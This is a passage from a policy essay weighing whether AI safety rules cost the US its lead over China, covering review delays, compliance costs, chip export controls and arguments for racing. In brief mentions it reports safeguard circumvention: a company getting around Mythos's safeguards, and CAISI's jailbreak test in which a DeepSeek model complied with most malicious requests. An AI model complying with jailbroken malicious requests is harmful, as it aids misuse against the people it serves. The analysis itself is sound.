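The race argument rests partly on the premise that rules slow American companies down enough to matter. That premise is easier to examine than China's intentions. Whether a rule slows a developer that much depends mainly on what the developer has to wait for.

Some rules only add paperwork, such as the incident reports that California and New York require. California's reporting deadline is only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Even then, engineers can keep training models while their colleagues write the report.

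Other rules make a developer wait before selling a finished model, as the federal review that Trump set up in June 2026 does. A third kind of rule, not found in any American law, would delay development itself, for example by requiring a licence before a company starts a large training run.

One American company, Anthropic, has delayed its own development, however. Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted this passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining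 Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

### Thirty days against a lead of six to nine months

If the American lead is the six to nine months that Sacks cited, a 30-day review, the maximum in Trump's order, equals 11 to 17 per cent of it. The 90 days in the draft Trump rejected equal 33 to 50 per cent. The United States would lose that much of its lead only if the developer stopped all development during the review and Chinese developers continued at full speed.

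A developer would normally keep using its chips to train the next model while officials test the finished one, so its best unreleased model is as good as it would have been without a review. Customers get each reviewed model 30 days late, but the delays do not accumulate, even if officials review every release. The lead that outsiders measure from release dates therefore shrinks by a month in total.

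Review delays accumulate if development stops during each review. A company that spends 90 days developing a model and then halts for a 30-day review is developing for only 90 of every 120 days. It loses three months a year, so a six-month lead is gone after two years. With 90-day reviews, it loses six months a year, and the lead is gone after one year.

Real companies probably fall between these cases, but much closer to the first. A company that releases a model late loses some customer feedback and some revenue that it could have spent on chips. Whether its researchers can use the new model during the review matters more. As AI does more of the work of AI research, keeping a company's own staff from using its best model starts to delay development too. The federal framework's reported limits on employees' access could therefore reduce the lead more than extending the review from 30 days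 to 60 would.

### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate for frontier models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The think tank costed the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. It counted only work that the rules would add to what developers already did:

- Internal testing by five extra people on San Francisco salaries, for three months on the smallest models it considered and 5.3 months on the largest.
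- Evaluation by outsiders, at about €100,000 to €410,000 per model.
- Technical documentation and a quality management system, at €360,000 per model.

Compliance would cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The think tank put the total investment in such a model at nearly €2 billion, so compliance would add 0.07 per cent. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing, it would add 1.34 per cent.

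The Future Society wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, and it called its calculations back-of-the-envelope. But even if its estimate were too low by a factor of ten, the cost would still be under 1 per cent for the largest models. A more serious problem is that the estimate is in euros, whereas a race depends on time. Five people's salaries for 5.3 months are trivial to a frontier company, but if it could not release its model until those five people had finished, the wait would be nearly as long as a six-month lead. Legislators who want to protect the lead should therefore ask how long a rule would delay a release before they ask how much compliance would cost.

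Critics of regulation have higher figures. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden. The department expected them to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Industry groups said this was far too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. The highest estimate was 1,140 hours in the first year. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but even 1,140 hours is only a little over half of one employee's working year.

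Rinehart's larger numbers come from broader rules. California's privacy rules on automated decisions could apply to as many as 52,000 businesses, and the state's economists expected them to cost $835 million in the first year. Compliance can also take up a much larger share of a small product's budget. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, and other work that puts the cost for some systems as high as €400,000. That sum is 0.02 per cent of the cost of a €2 billion model, but it could make a hiring tool that cost €500,000 to build unviable. These costs are a reason to worry about AI adoption, but they have little effect on how soon an American company trains a better frontier model.

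### Studies of regulation and innovation

Compliance costs leave out the products that companies never try to build because of a rule. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) measured this effect using French labour law. Once a French company has 50 employees, it takes on several new duties, such as setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll. If these duties discourage innovation, companies just below the threshold should innovate less, because a successful invention might push them over it.

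Aghion and colleagues found a sharp dip in the share of innovative companies just below 50 employees. Larger and smaller companies might differ in other ways, so they also looked at what happened when demand grew in a company's export markets. Companies generally patented more in response, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the threshold. Using a model of the whole economy, the economists estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent.

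This is good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation even when the direct costs are modest. If a rule slowed American AI progress by the same 5.7 per cent, developers would lose about three weeks a year. But nobody has shown that the figure applies to AI. The French effect came largely from companies avoiding growth, and the leading AI companies will not shrink below $500 million in revenue to escape SB 53. The French regulation also reduced only incremental patents. Companies near the threshold were as likely as before to attempt a radical invention, because only a big success made crossing the threshold worthwhile.

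*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) cites evidence against this last finding, suggesting that the EU's privacy law dampened radical innovation and shifted effort towards incremental work. That would be worse for a country trying to stay at the frontier. The review, which Amazon, Microsoft and several European regulators supported, concludes that the effect of regulation depends on its design. Companies innovate more under rules that set a demanding goal and let them choose how to meet it. Very weak rules may add costs without changing what companies do, which is a fair worry about a transparency law.

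American officials often point to Europe. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned that the EU was "late to the race" because its digital rules had stifled progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, disputes that explanation. She attributes Europe's lag to other differences from the United States:

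- Europe is split into many national markets with different languages and laws.
- Its companies struggle to raise large sums after their early funding rounds.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failure, which discourages risky ventures.
- It attracts fewer talented immigrants.
- Its labour laws make it harder to dismiss workers, and some of its countries enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

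Bradford shows that Europe would probably lag behind the United States even without its digital rules. Those rules may also hold it back, since a country can have several handicaps at once. Some of the other causes she identifies are themselves regulations. One is labour law, which Aghion and colleagues studied. Another is that companies face 27 sets of national laws, which is the same kind of problem that opponents of state AI laws describe. Her evidence therefore supports a federal safety law better than separate state laws.

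### China's own release rules

Chinese developers have had to comply with AI rules throughout the period in which they caught up. Regulators adopted rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, and their measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. It must also use lawfully obtained training data and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test their models with at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time.

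China's measures mainly govern release. They exempt research and internal use, so a laboratory can train whatever it likes before it applies to serve the public. Compliance Week calls the system, which China published in 2023, a gate, and notes that Beijing could extend it to newer dangers with a short list of additions. Unlike the American federal review, China's assessment is compulsory.

Under these rules, DeepSeek produced the models that alarmed investors in early 2025. By August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues judged that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) says Kimi K3 reached frontier-level capability, but at prices that gave it no clear advantage over its competitors.

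Mandatory checks before release are therefore compatible with fast progress. They may still have slowed Chinese developers, since nobody can observe how far those developers would have got without them. China's experience may also not fully apply to the US, because catching up is easier than leading and testing for forbidden political content is different from testing for hacking ability. But if Washington made a short review compulsory, American companies would face a burden that their Chinese competitors have faced in some form for three years.

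### Chips, power, people and secrets

Rules on developers are one of several influences on the lead. Chhabra (2025), representing Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In a policy paper on 2028, Anthropic called computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. It cited a forecast that Huawei's total computing output would drop to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese companies that chip controls would weaken.

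Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, arguing that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined it. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* mentions a Chinese model from June 2026 that was reportedly trained on Chinese chips and might match Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity. If both reports are right, controls on American chips can slow China but cannot keep the US lead constant.

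AI chips can't run without electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). If it waits six months for a grid connection, its owner loses six months of training and research on its chips, whereas a review before a model's release leaves the chips running. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that Anthropic asked the White House in March 2025 to act on both energy and export controls, a combination that set it apart from Microsoft and Nvidia.

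The lead also depends on talent. Bradford cites a study finding that 55 per cent of America's billion-dollar start-ups had an immigrant founder, or 64 per cent counting the children of immigrants. This does not show how many months an extra researcher adds to the lead, but a researcher whom the country turns away may also go to work for a competitor.

The last influence is secrecy. Keeping a dangerous model off the market makes its weights a more attractive target for theft. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Commission that China's reasons for stealing American AI were growing, because the best models now gave an advantage in cyber operations. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, so if China wanted to know what the model could do, "they have to steal it". The company also held a backlog of thousands of undisclosed software flaws. A government that asks for restricted releases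 therefore has more reason to care how well the developer guards the weights.

### Chip export policy from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the administration tightened the limits to cover those too. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was slower still.

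In January 2025, during his last days in office, Biden introduced the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put export controls on the weights of some AI models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump's policy on direct sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April his administration required a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped the sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same peak speed, which makes it more than six times as fast as the H20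 and faster than the Huawei chips at Horinger.

Policy then turned back towards restriction. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a 132-page rule on overseas data centres. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from China and other "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported. The rule has two main parts, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains:

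1. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
2. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of Horinger's estimated capacity. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule as written is strict, but to enforce it officials will have to find out who is renting computers in other countries, often through intermediaries.

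Commerce put the rule into effect on 19 November without asking for comments beforehand, which shows that the administration can impose binding rules on American technology companies quickly when it wants to. The administration may have acted for reasons besides the AI lead. Jensen Huang had stepped down from Nvidia days earlier, amid scrutiny of $12 billion in chip deals with the company Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have reached China. Business Standard reported that the affair had emboldened members of Congress who wanted stricter controls.

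In the same rule, Commerce tightened controls on chips used to train AI models and formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including its dedicated export classification for model weights.

### Would a government that put the lead first have chosen this mix?

A government that cared most about having the best models would have started with the measures that add or protect the most months of lead. These effects are hard to estimate, but some are clearly larger than others. Parekh's forecast implies that the November action against smuggling, remote access and distillation would add three to six months to the American lead. Ahmed also named export controls and the crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. A 30-day review shortens the lead by one month at most if officials review a single release, and by almost nothing if development continues during the review.

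In 2025 the Trump administration presented rules on developers as the main threat to American leadership, while it moved towards letting China buy better chips. Trump also revoked Biden's AI order, ending the requirement that frontier developers tell the government how they protected their model weights. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to work in the United States. Each decision may have had other merits, but none is what one would expect from an official trying to maximise the American lead in capability.

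The chip sales to China make more sense if the goal is wide adoption of American technology. Nvidia argued that Chinese developers who could not buy its chips would build on Huawei's instead, and that a Chinese alternative would then spread to other countries. Sales also bring in money for American research. On this view, keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology is worth losing some of the American lead in capability.

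But other decisions were bad for adoption. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models. The next day the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and promoted it as access without borders, according to Lawfare. A Japanese company advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. Foreign customers who had seen a leading American product become unavailable to them had good reason to consider these offers.

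Together, these decisions look more like responses to whichever company, ally or scandal was most pressing than a plan for either goal. Governments often work this way, and the leadership goal may have influenced each decision without determining it. But an official who opposes a 30-day review because it could reduce the US lead should be able to explain why the chip sales were worth that risk.

### Rules that protect the lead

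Some safety and security rules could extend the US lead. The simplest example is preventing the theft of model weights, which can be worth doing even if it slows development.

Let L be the lead, d the delay needed to improve security, and q and q′ the chances of theft before and after the improvement. If theft would wipe out the lead, the expected lead is (1 − q)L without the improvement and (1 − q′)(L − d) with it. The delay therefore increases the expected lead if it cuts the chance of theft by more than (1 − q′)d/L, which is never more than d/L. For a six-week delay and a lead of six to nine months, d/L is 16 to 23 per cent. Waiting would increase the expected lead of a company that expects to cut the chance of theft from 40 per cent to 10, but not of one that can cut it only from 5 per cent to 2.

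This calculation overstates the benefit of waiting, because a company that has lost its weights can train a better model and rebuild some of the lead. It also overstates the delay, because a company can do much of the security work, such as vetting staff and limiting who can copy the weights, while training continues. The case for making such measures compulsory is that a theft from one company hurts the whole country's position, but the company pays for all the security itself, so it will tend to buy less than the country needs.

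A disaster could also end the lead. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, although the accident killed nobody. A similar halt to American AI development would last longer than a lead of six to nine months. Rules that made such a disaster less likely would protect the lead even if they slowed development by a few weeks. The rules would not help if a Chinese open model caused the disaster and Congress reacted by restricting American companies.

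The controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show on a small scale how alarm can interrupt American AI development. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, officials acted after another company reported getting around the safeguards on Mythos, but Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding. The government did not publish the letter imposing the controls. Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a legislative framework, officials can regulate AI companies only through such improvised measures. A 30-day review with published criteria would let companies plan ahead, which they cannot do when a letter can take their best product off the market.

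A more ambitious version of the argument holds that regulation at home would slow China too. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports an analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat towing China on water skis. According to the analysis, slower American progress would also slow Chinese laboratories, because they train their models partly on the outputs of American ones.

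The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a skier keeps drifting toward the boat after it stops. A laboratory that relied entirely on American models could likewise catch up with a stationary frontier, although it could not pass it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The larger the derived part, the more safely American companies could slow down, provided they also cut off the supply.

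Nobody knows how much of its lead the United States would lose if regulation slowed its AI companies. That depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on American models. American officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much effect on K3. If he is right, Moonshot could do more on its own than the officials assumed, and the United States would lose more of its lead by slowing down.

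The protection argument also works only for delays that are short compared with the lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making superintelligent AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a six-month lead gives the United States time to improve security and do more testing, but it would need China's agreement to get the rest of that time.

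## The case for making leadership the objective

How much delay the United States should accept for the sake of safety depends on what its lead is worth. People who want leadership to come first give four main reasons. The first country to build very advanced AI may gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Democracies should control the technology because authoritarian governments would abuse it. A lead gives developers time for safety work. And the country whose AI the world adopts can shape the world's standards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes all four arguments, but someone could accept any one and reject the others.

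### A decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and forceful version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He compares the first country to build superintelligence with the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in military technology, such as guided bombs, stealth and better tank sights.

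He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI systems would do the research. Billions of automated scientists and engineers might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. The leading country might be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

If each year of lead is worth ten years of ordinary progress, the present American lead of six to nine months is worth five to seven and a half years, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner allows that a few months could still be decisive if AI went from human level to far beyond it in that time. His argument therefore depends on how fast AI can improve itself. The leader would also have to turn new designs into working weapons before its rival copied or stole them.

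In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which sponsored the Gallup survey on AI rules, made an economic version of the argument in a memo to Trump's transition team, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. The group described AGI as the next general-purpose technology, one that changes most of the economy as electricity did, and said decisive action on AGI could "secure dominance for the next century". It also named two Chinese institutes that openly pursue AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. These institutes are better evidence of official Chinese interest in AGI than the 2017 plan, but they are not enough to show that China as a country is racing to build it.

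Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has the best-known reply. He told a podcast of the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he had studied the two industrial revolutions and the competition between the United States and Japan in information technology. He concluded that how widely a country uses a new technology matters more to its rise than dominating the newest industries, which is the usual explanation. Japan, for instance, took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the American economy. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book, concludes from it that no country can monopolise a general-purpose technology such as AI. If AGI resembles electricity, as the memo to Trump's team suggested, inventing it first matters less than spreading its use throughout the economy.

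China is much better at inventing technology than at adopting it, by Ding's measures. He sorted the indicators in a global innovation index into those two groups in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his 2023 testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee. On average, China ranked about 14th for innovation and 47th for adoption, compared with 12th and 27th for the United States. The index dates from 2020, so it doesn't show how quickly Chinese companies have adopted AI since.

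Ding told the senators that his findings had less bearing on military power, but he has since applied them to it too. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, he writes that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics. He expects AI to take time too, because organisations have to change how they work. For example, three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a while cleaning up "AI slop".

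Ding's reply is weakest for hacking, because a small team at an intelligence agency can use a model to find software flaws without waiting for the whole army to reorganise. Some of his evidence is also out of date. In 2023 he thought Chinese language models trailed by years rather than months, which current estimates contradict. A reader of his newsletter objected that he had hardly considered the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself.

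Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model for the research organisation RAND that helps to locate the disagreement. It follows a leader and a follower for 20 years. Let *x* be the gap between them in the quality of their AI, and *z* the gap in how widely they use it. When chips are plentiful, the gaps change like this:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + *bz*

β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens use. The coefficients *a* and *b* are the rates at which each gap would grow by itself. If followers can copy and catch up, both are negative, and the lead fades as long as *ab* is greater than βρ. Suppose each gap would shrink by itself at 20 per cent a year, so that *ab* is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1 and grows if both are 0.3. But if AI improves itself fast enough for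 the leader to pull away, *a* is positive and the lead always grows.

Sytsma ran the full model, which also covers computer hardware and capital, 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In about a fifth, the gap was on course to close.

These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma chose to draw *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made it positive in about 2,500 runs. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Whether Aschenbrenner or Ding is right therefore depends mostly on whether self-improving AI lets the leader pull away. The length of the head start mattered less. When investment adjusted quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent. The model also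 leaves out a main reason for not racing, because it assumes that AGI works as intended and that people keep control of it.

### Democratic control

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an informer can watch only so many neighbours. Aschenbrenner fears that robots and AI systems loyal to one leader would remove these limits, allowing a dictator to rule permanently without worrying about a coup or a revolt. Anthropic makes a similar argument and cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and mass surveillance.

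Aschenbrenner writes that he prefers a political system that allows people to disagree and correct mistakes because he does not know what the right values are. He does not base his case for US leadership on American values being better.

The argument justifies a race only if an American lead limits what the Chinese government can do. A lead would do little to limit repression inside China, because the police could read everyone's messages with a model eight months behind the best. It matters more for what China could impose on other countries. But Ding thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian rule taking hold around the world. He compares this fear to the old hope that the internet would spread democracy, which it failed to do in China, Russia or Iran.

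A more basic objection is that winning the race does not limit what the American government or an American company does with the technology. AI that lets a dictator rule without the cooperation of soldiers and officials would also help an elected president or a chief executive do so. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with superintelligence would face a "terrible temptation" to use it against opponents, and he hopes to rely on the wisdom of the framers of the US Constitution. But constitutional checks depend partly on officials who can refuse an unlawful order, and he expects AI to remove that safeguard.

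Some supporters of a national project want to build in new checks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked. But an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval, so Congress would have to design something stricter.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, published in December 2025, Nick Marsh proposed a joint House and Senate committee that could subpoena the leaders of AI companies. He considers the United States fairly resistant to coups and sees much of the danger in company leaders acting secretly. He also thinks a race would make oversight harder, because leaders could claim that they needed exclusive access to the best models for strategic reasons and that transparency would slow the country down.

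The case for democratic control is therefore strongest when the winning country's laws keep the technology under democratic control. If the country gives up those laws to win, there is much less reason to prefer its victory.

### Time for safety

A developer that is two months ahead cannot spend six months checking that its model is safe without falling behind, but one that is two years ahead can. Aschenbrenner calls using lead time for safety "cashing in" part of the lead. He considers a treaty too unstable to rely on, since a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage. He would rather have the United States get far enough ahead to be sure of winning and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

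Anthropic adds that American developers currently take more care over safety than Chinese ones. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When CAISI tried a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These figures are good evidence about protection against misuse, but much weaker evidence that American developers could control a superintelligent system, which nobody has yet had to do.

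The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has thought in detail about how a country might spend a lead. Marsh described the group's four plans in his December 2025 post, which he wrote for its blog:

- **Plan A:** The United States and China agree to slow down, and each verifies that the other is complying.
- **Plan B, "burn the lead":** The US government builds a lead of at least a year and then uses it up on alignment research, much of it done by AI. It works with willing developers and sabotages the others, including Chinese ones.
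- **Plan C:** With little government involvement, companies that are somewhat worried about alignment gather as much computing power as they can, so that they can afford to slow down later.
- **Plan D:** Companies race to superintelligence, and the leading one is not worried about alignment.

The group changed the labels in July 2026. "Burn the lead" is now Plan C and includes strong safety regulation, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*.

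By most estimates, the US lead over China is less than a year, which leaves little time to slow down. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but even that may be too short. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario the group recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, ten times the length of a one-year lead. Larsen, speaking to Axios about the plan, wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios' *First look* (2026)).

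A country that spends its whole lead also ends up level with its rival. If the rival's system is unsafe, the leader's research protects people only if the rival adopts it or the leader can stop the rival. This may be why Marsh's version of the plan includes sabotage. He lists four ways a race could end:

1. The United States gains a decisive advantage and imposes its will on China and everyone else.
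2. It hands control to AI systems that may be misaligned.
3. China sees what is coming and escalates, perhaps to a world war.
4. The two countries make a deal after all, but under worse conditions.

Aschenbrenner wants a deal once the United States is sure to win, whereas Marsh wants one as early as possible. A longer lead gives China more reason to negotiate, but it can also give the United States less reason to. Waiting also makes a deal harder to verify, because there will be more chips to track and China will make more of them itself. To keep a deal possible, Marsh wants the government to start a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them. He also wants the government to develop equipment that lets data centres run approved models but not train new ones.

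The hardest part of burning a lead is getting the leader to stop. The leading American companies are so close together that if one waited a year, another would overtake it long before China caught up. Only the government could make them all wait. Officials might not want to, because the argument about a decisive advantage makes every month seem precious. A model that frightened its developers into wanting a pause would also look like a weapon too important to delay. Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining for six weeks shows that a leading company will sometimes wait, but that delay is only about a ninth of a year.

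A government is more likely to stop if it has decided beforehand what would make it stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what the government should do if it took direct control of AGI development. It recommends continually assessing whether the project is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and keeping the option to turn away from rapid development.

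Congress could do something similar for private developers by specifying test results that would trigger a halt and naming an official who could order one. Trump's June 2026 order contains no such rule. Without one, American companies might use a longer lead over China just to keep competing with one another.

### Standards and adoption

The 2025 action plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Suppose a bank in Indonesia builds its systems around an American model. Changing supplier later would be expensive, and the bank's engineers would be used to the American company's methods. When an international body wrote a standard for, say, how AI agents identify themselves, the company could offer a method that thousands of customers already used.

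Some Chinese thinkers see the same opportunity. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges China to win over third countries with open-source models and low prices. He calls this encircling the cities from the countryside, a phrase from Mao's strategy in the Chinese civil war.

A country does not need to reach AGI first to do any of this. Many customers would choose a cheap model that works, as Airbnb did, whichever country was a few months ahead. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the two goals can depend on opposite assumptions. People who put the frontier first assume that breakthroughs are hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume that they are easy to copy. Keeping a country's best models scarce can make sense if copying is hard, but if it is easy, scarcity gains the country little and drives customers to its rivals.

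Ding doubts that users have to choose between a wholly American and a wholly Chinese system. The American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it used to offer a version of another, DeepSeek's R1, with extra training to remove the Chinese government's censorship. Open models are easier to adapt in this way than closed ones, so an American company that sells a closed model may keep more influence over its users.

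A country can also set standards without making the technology. The European Union's privacy law changed how American companies handle personal data around the world, even though few of the largest technology companies are European. Foreign governments looking for a model for their own AI rules can only copy rules that exist. Trahan's hope that her bill would set the global standard depends on this reasoning.

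Foreign adoption may add little to a decisive economic advantage. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower limited the leader's spread into other countries once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength version of this policy prevented the hundredfold gap in less than 1 per cent of runs with self-improving AI and in about 15 per cent of the others. The model has no separate foreign markets, so this is only a rough test, but it suggests that people who expect self-improving AI to decide the contest should care much less about foreign sales of AI products.

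### Which goals and policies the arguments support

| Argument | Goal it supports | Main policies it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | AGI, if AI can rapidly improve itself; otherwise mainly adoption | Chip controls, laboratory security, faster construction of data centres |
| Democratic control | Capability, or AGI if its first holder could keep power permanently | Export controls, and legal limits on American officials and companies |
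| Time for safety | Capability, with a lead of at least a year | Power to make all American developers stop |
| Standards | Adoption | Open export markets, help for users, rules that other countries would copy |

The race has a finish line only if a country can gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic wants the United States to stay well ahead, but it rejects the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) also disputes that there is a single finish line and a single victor. In a continuing contest, the United States can make up a month lost to a safety review.

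Those who most emphasize a decisive advantage want the government to do more. The Special Competitive Studies Project called for several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the U.S.-China Commission had already asked for one. Under the Project's plan, a general would run a large AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington. The group also wanted strict export controls, options for attacking hostile AGI systems, and mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI developers. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to guard their secrets tightly and work with the military and intelligence agencies. Most of the rules he criticizes are ones that delay construction. He notes that China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while American projects wait years for permits and environmental reviews.

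Others use the same fear of China to oppose safety rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs Leading the Future, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). That risk is a reason to oppose a rule that would stop American development for many months while China continued, but also to require American companies to protect their model weights.

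The adoption goal is a broader reason to limit regulation, because compliance costs and sudden export restrictions harm adoption more than frontier research. But Ding, whose work gives that goal its best historical support, did not think it required leaving developers unregulated. In 2023 he told the Senate that claims American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water". To spread AI through the economy, he wanted the government to support community colleges and pay for centres that help small businesses use it.

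## The case against racing, and what race models show

Supporters of an American lead say that it allows time for safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to examine how many precautions a developer can take when a competitor is close behind and willing to cut corners. The model supports their claim, but in it the leader can also take more precautions if its rival is less afraid of losing.

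### How much safety a lead can buy

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

- Capability (c) is the team's skill at building AI.
- The safety level (s) runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for total safety. It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.
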